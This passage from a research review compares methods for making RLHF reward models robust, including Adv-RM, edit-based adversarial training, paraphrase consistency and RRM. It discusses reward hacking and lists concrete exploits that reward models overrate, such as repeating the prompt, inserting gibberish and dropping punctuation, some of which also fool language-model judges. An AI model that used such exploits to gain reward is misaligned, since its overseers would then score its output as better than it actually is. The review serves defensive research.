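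Both methods favour responses that the reward model overrates, much as projected gradient descent favours pixel changes that raise a classifier's loss. In the invented example, choosing the higher-scoring response would return the faulty one. Reward hacking is the term for a policy gaining reward through such errors without getting better by human judgment. Length is a common cause. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) points out that if 80% of the preferred responses in the training data were the longer ones, a reward model could reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. In the paper's own data, about 60% of the preferred responses were the longer ones.

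A policy can write anything, limited only by the penalty for drifting from its starting model, whereas an attacker may be allowed to change a picture only slightly. A reward model that withstands small edits can therefore still overrate a strange response, just as a robust speech network can still have metamers that sound like noise to people.

Robustness could improve a reward model's resistance to attack, its agreement with people's choices on new pairs, or the quality of the policy trained on it. A gain in one doesn't guarantee a gain in another. If a model gave every response the same score, no attack could raise its scores, but it would be useless for predicting preferences. A model could also rank ordinary pairs as people do and still overrate gibberish that isn't in the test pairs, which a policy could eventually learn to produce.

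### Searching for overrated responses

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that separately trained preference models, another name for reward models, diverge at high scores. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use such disagreement to find errors. Their method, Adv-RM, works as follows:

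1. Take the reward model under attack, *R*₁, and a second one, *R*₂, and rescale both so that their scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Use reinforcement learning to train an adversarial policy to write responses that *R*₁ scores highly and *R*₂ scores very low.
3. Keep the responses that *R*₁ scores above its average for ordinary responses to the same prompt, and on which the two models disagree unusually strongly (more than 1.96 standard deviations above normal).
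4. Pair each of them with an ordinary response that *R*₁ scores above average, and mark the ordinary one as preferred.
5. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, train a new reward model from scratch, and repeat the search on it.

The adversarial policy's reward in step 2 is

$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

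*T*(*x*) is the average score from step 3, and *C* is a constant large enough that the second case is always worse than the first. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ from 8 to 12. With λ = 10, a faulty response that *R*₁ scores at 2.0 and *R*₂ at −1.0 gets a reward of 12, while a response that both models score at 2.0 gets −18. The search therefore avoids responses that both models rate highly, many of which are probably good.

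No person labels the new pairs, so the method assumes that strong disagreement indicates low quality. Bukharin and colleagues tested this assumption using a large reward model in place of human judgement. Disagreement was almost uncorrelated with quality for ordinary responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 for responses from the adversarial policy.

Four annotators judged attacks on three existing reward models, with 50 samples for each attack method, without knowing which method had produced a response. They confirmed that the reward model had scored the worse response higher in 100% of the Adv-RM pairs for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. When the attack was a policy trained for too long on the same reward model, the rates were 18% to 24%. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt,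 the Llama model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4 to text without punctuation.

Language-model judges often disagreed with the human annotators. Llama 405B rated the response that Nemotron-70B favoured as worse in only 24% of the pairs, compared with 83% for people and 71% for another judge, DeepSeek-R1. Part of the gap arises because the judges were held to a stricter rule: they had to give the same answer with the responses in either order. But Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the adversarial responses also fool the judges. This matters because language models judged nearly all the policies described below.

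### Resistance to attack

The attack became less successful with each round of Adv-RM training, and after two rounds it no longer worked. These tests used DeepSeek-R1 as the judge and the same type of attack that had supplied the training pairs. This type of attack also cannot find a response that both reward models overrate.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested whether training against one kind of attack protects against others. They trained reward models, starting from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and two kinds of model used in search engines. For three of the attacks, they took a response that people or the dataset had marked as worse and edited it until its score exceeded that of the better response:

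- "Rudimentary" edits insert, delete or swap characters, and duplicate, delete or swap words.
- Token swaps use HotFlip's gradient estimate to choose replacements.
- Contextual swaps use replacements that another language model finds plausible in the sentence.

The search scored 256 edited versions at each step, for up to 512 steps. The fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into the better response and succeeds if the score rises at all. These tests require no judge, because the attacked text either was worse to begin with or has gained only irrelevant content.

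To train against edits and insertions, Tamber and colleagues made an altered version *y*′ of each response *y* and added a penalty to the usual loss:

$$w\cdot\max\big(0,\;r(x,y')-r(x,y)\big)^2$$

If a response scores 1.2 and its altered version 1.5, the penalty is 0.09*w*. If the altered version scores 0.8, there is no penalty. This one-sided penalty suits human judgement better than requiring equal scores, because people may reasonably think less of a response full of typos but have no reason to think more of it. Other versions of the reward model were trained on embeddings perturbed by one step of projected gradient descent, or trained to give paraphrases similar scores. The combined method used everything except the paraphrase training.

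The table shows each attack's success rate at medium training strength. A lower rate is better for the reward model. The last column shows accuracy on the human-preference part of PPE, a benchmark of people's choices between responses.

| Training | Rudimentary edits | Token swaps | Contextual swaps | Inserted sentence | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% | 61.3% |
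| Rudimentary edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% | 61.4% |
| Token swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% | 61.5% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% | 60.9% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% | 61.0% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% | 60.7% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% | 60.7% |

Training on simple edits or token swaps gave some protection against both, but did little against inserted sentences. Training on inserted sentences nearly eliminated that weakness. It also helped somewhat against edits, and did so more than perturbing the embeddings. The weak effect of embedding perturbations matches the earlier results for text classifiers. At the highest strength, these perturbations raised the success rate of inserted sentences from 2.33% to 4.01%.

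No method stopped the contextual swaps, but the combined training raised the average number of steps they needed from 49 to 83, an improvement the success rates don't reflect. For rudimentary edits, the average rose from 98 to 276. In some of the "successful" swaps, the reward model's judgement may also have been correct. One search began with a compliant answer to a harmful request and ended with text stating that such content is illegal and not allowed. A person might well prefer the edited answer. Nobody asked people to rate the edited texts, so it is unknown how often this happened.

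### Agreement with held-out preferences

Agreement with people, shown in the last column of the table, hardly changes. The combined training lowered the success rate of token swaps by about 31 percentage points, while agreement fell by 0.6 points. Stronger training gave similar results. After the strongest training on rudimentary edits, attacks of that kind succeeded only 29.7% of the time, and agreement was 61.6%. For a larger, eight-billion-parameter reward model, agreement rose from 63.4% to 64.2% with medium combined training and to 63.9% with high. Tamber and colleagues give no error margins for these figures. Much greater resistance to attack therefore brought at most a slight gain in agreement with human choices.

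The other studies used RewardBench, which contains pairs of responses covering chat, safety and reasoning. Many of the pairs were designed so that one response is right, such as a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem, so RewardBench measures human preference less directly than PPE does. Adv-RM raised the average score from 83.3% to 84.0%. Accuracy rose on difficult chat questions (61.2% to 64.0%) and reasoning (89.4% to 90.7%) but fell slightly on easy chat and safety. Bukharin and colleagues used RewardBench scores to choose which version of each reward model to keep, so this was not a fully independent test.

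Accuracy on ordinary pairs can also fall as a model becomes more consistent. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better, such as adding typos, paraphrasing, or putting quotation marks around both responses. Leading reward models made many more mistakes on the altered pairs. On mathematics problems, swapping the formats of the two responses' final answers could lower accuracy from over 95% to 73%. *reWordBench* used changes written in advance and did not search for the ones that caused the most mistakes in a particular model.

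Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give a response *y* and its paraphrase *ỹ* similar scores. With *s* for the score in the training data, the loss is

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

As a control, they trained another model without the second term. It used the same paraphrases as extra examples, each with the score of the original response. The table gives accuracy on the original pairs, then on the altered ones.

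| Type of pair | Standard | Paraphrases as extra data | Paraphrases with similarity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The similarity term lowered accuracy on the original pairs in all four categories and raised it on the altered pairs in three. Wu and colleagues consider the altered pairs a better guide to real quality, because models may have overfitted to RewardBench. That is plausible, but the altered pairs keep the original labels, and nobody asked people to compare the altered responses.

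Training on paraphrases helped with many other alterations in this study, but it gave almost no protection in the experiments by Tamber and colleagues. The two results are compatible because a fixed alteration, such as a typo, tests how a model handles typical changes, whereas a search over hundreds of steps looks for the worst ones. The paraphrase term also had a weight of 10 in one study and about 0.001 in the other, although the two losses use different scales.

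### More varied data as an alternative explanation

The control that used paraphrases only as extra training data separates the effect of more varied text from the effect of enforcing consistency. The extra data produced 2.5 of the 4.3 points gained on altered chat pairs, 1.1 of the 3.2 on reasoning and 0.5 of the 3.6 on difficult chat. The similarity term, which enforces consistency, produced the rest.

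Liu and colleagues' method, RRM, has no such control. It pairs each response with responses written for other prompts. A response to the right prompt is always labelled better than an unrelated one, and two unrelated responses are labelled a tie. An unrelated response can be long, well formatted and confident and still be labelled worse, so these features no longer predict the label. Liu and colleagues kept the new pairs on which a first reward model was off by at least 20 percentage points. Like adversarial training, this concentrates on errors, but it doesn't optimise anything to cause them.

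Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, the largest gain among these methods. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat and from 78.5% to 83.9% on safety, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. The training data also grew from 700,000 to 2.4 million pairs. Without a model trained on the same number of ordinary pairs, we cannot tell how much of the gain comes from more data and training.

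Adv-RM adds far fewer pairs, so their number is unlikely to explain its effects, though their variety might. A useful control would add 1,000 responses spoiled at random, for instance by removing punctuation or inserting gibberish. Tamber and colleagues did not train on their edited texts without the penalty either, and their 0.8-point gain for the larger model could come from added variety or from chance.

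Ordinary preference data can also make reward models more robust. Tamber and colleagues attacked Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs and, as far as they know, without adversarial training. Rudimentary edits succeeded against the three-billion-parameter version 57.3% of the time, about as often as against models given their own combined training. The edits succeeded much more often against the larger and smaller versions (84.0% and 86.0%), so more data does not reliably make reward models more robust.

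Cleaner data may improve agreement more than adversarial examples do. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, trained two reward models together, each selecting the lowest-loss pairs for the other to learn from. This is nearly the opposite of adversarial training, because it discards the hardest pairs on the assumption that many are mislabelled. For models trained on a widely used set of human preferences, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 66.5% to 77.6%. The baseline was low, so the gain is not directly comparable with that of Adv-RM, but it means that higher accuracy alone doesn't show that training against attacks helps.

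### Policies trained on robust reward models

The evidence that robust reward models produce better policies is stronger than the evidence that they agree better with people, but it comes from language-model judges. Tamber and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with their standard and combined reward models and compared the resulting policies' answers to 1,774 prompts. Gemini 3 Flash judged each pair of answers in both orders.

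| Reward model compared with the standard one | β | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined, medium strength | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| Combined, medium strength | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |
| Combined, high strength | 0.01 | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% |
| Combined, high strength | 0.02 | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% |

All four differences in the judge's average score were small (0.07 to 0.10 on a scale from −2 to 2) but statistically significant. The policies trained on robust reward models also drifted less from the starting model, which Tamber and colleagues see as a sign of less reward hacking. Smaller drift alone probably does not explain the better answers. Doubling the penalty β should also reduce drift, but with the standard reward model it lowered the policy's win rate against the untrained model from 55.5% to 52.5%.

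The high-strength reward model was no more accurate than the standard one on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark (70.3% for both), and only half a point better on PPE. Policies trained with it still received better ratings. One would expect this if robustness matters mainly for unusual responses, which appear during policy training but rarely in preference datasets.

The results for Adv-RM are similar. When a large reward model stood in for human judgement, the best policy was only slightly better than with ordinary training, but quality declined much less as training continued. With real preference data, the policy kept improving over the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training. Llama 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and another reward model scored these policies on 128 prompts. RRM also performed well in this comparison, but its training was less stable.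 Adv-RM needed about three times the computing time of ordinary training.

Liu and colleagues tested the policies on two benchmarks that use language models as judges. On MT-Bench, the policy trained with RRM scored 8.31 out of 10, compared with 7.27 for the standard reward model. On AlpacaEval-2, which compares answers with GPT-4's, RRM raised the win rate from 33.5% to 52.5% with a correction for length, but only from 41.1% to 43.3% without it. The average response shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters, so much of the improvement came from getting similar ratings with shorter answers. ODIN, which removes only the influence of length, scored 8.39 on MT-Bench and had a corrected win rate of 48.3%.

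In Wu and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged that the reward model trained on paraphrases led to better responses than the standard one in up to 59% of cases. Llama had also written the paraphrases used in training, which could have favoured the robust reward model if that model learned to value Llama's style. None of these studies had people compare responses from policies trained on robust reward models. Such a comparison would be especially valuable because a judge often overlooked the faults that annotators saw in Adv-RM's attacks.

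### Scores without representations

All of these studies test reward models through their scores, and none examines the activations behind those scores. A score is a single number, so two models can rank responses identically while representing them very differently. An improvement could also be narrow, since a reward model might learn to subtract points for missing punctuation and repeated prompts but otherwise represent text as before. Bukharin and colleagues found that adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the resulting policies worse, and they suspect overfitting because the pairs are not very diverse. That fits a narrow correction better than a general change in what the model represents.

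Adv-RM's search resembles the readable-optimisation test for text models, since it also looks for text that maximises a model's output. Against standard reward models, it found responses that people recognised as bad. It found none that succeeded against the second-round model, but training had targeted exactly such responses. This result was therefore a goal of the training, whereas the readable gradients of image classifiers are a side effect. A more informative experiment would run two searches from the same language model, one for responses that score highly under a standard reward model and one for responses that score highly under a reward model trained only on small edits. People would then rate the responses without knowing which reward model each came from. If they rated the second set higher, robustness to edits would have made the reward model's scores more like people's judgements.
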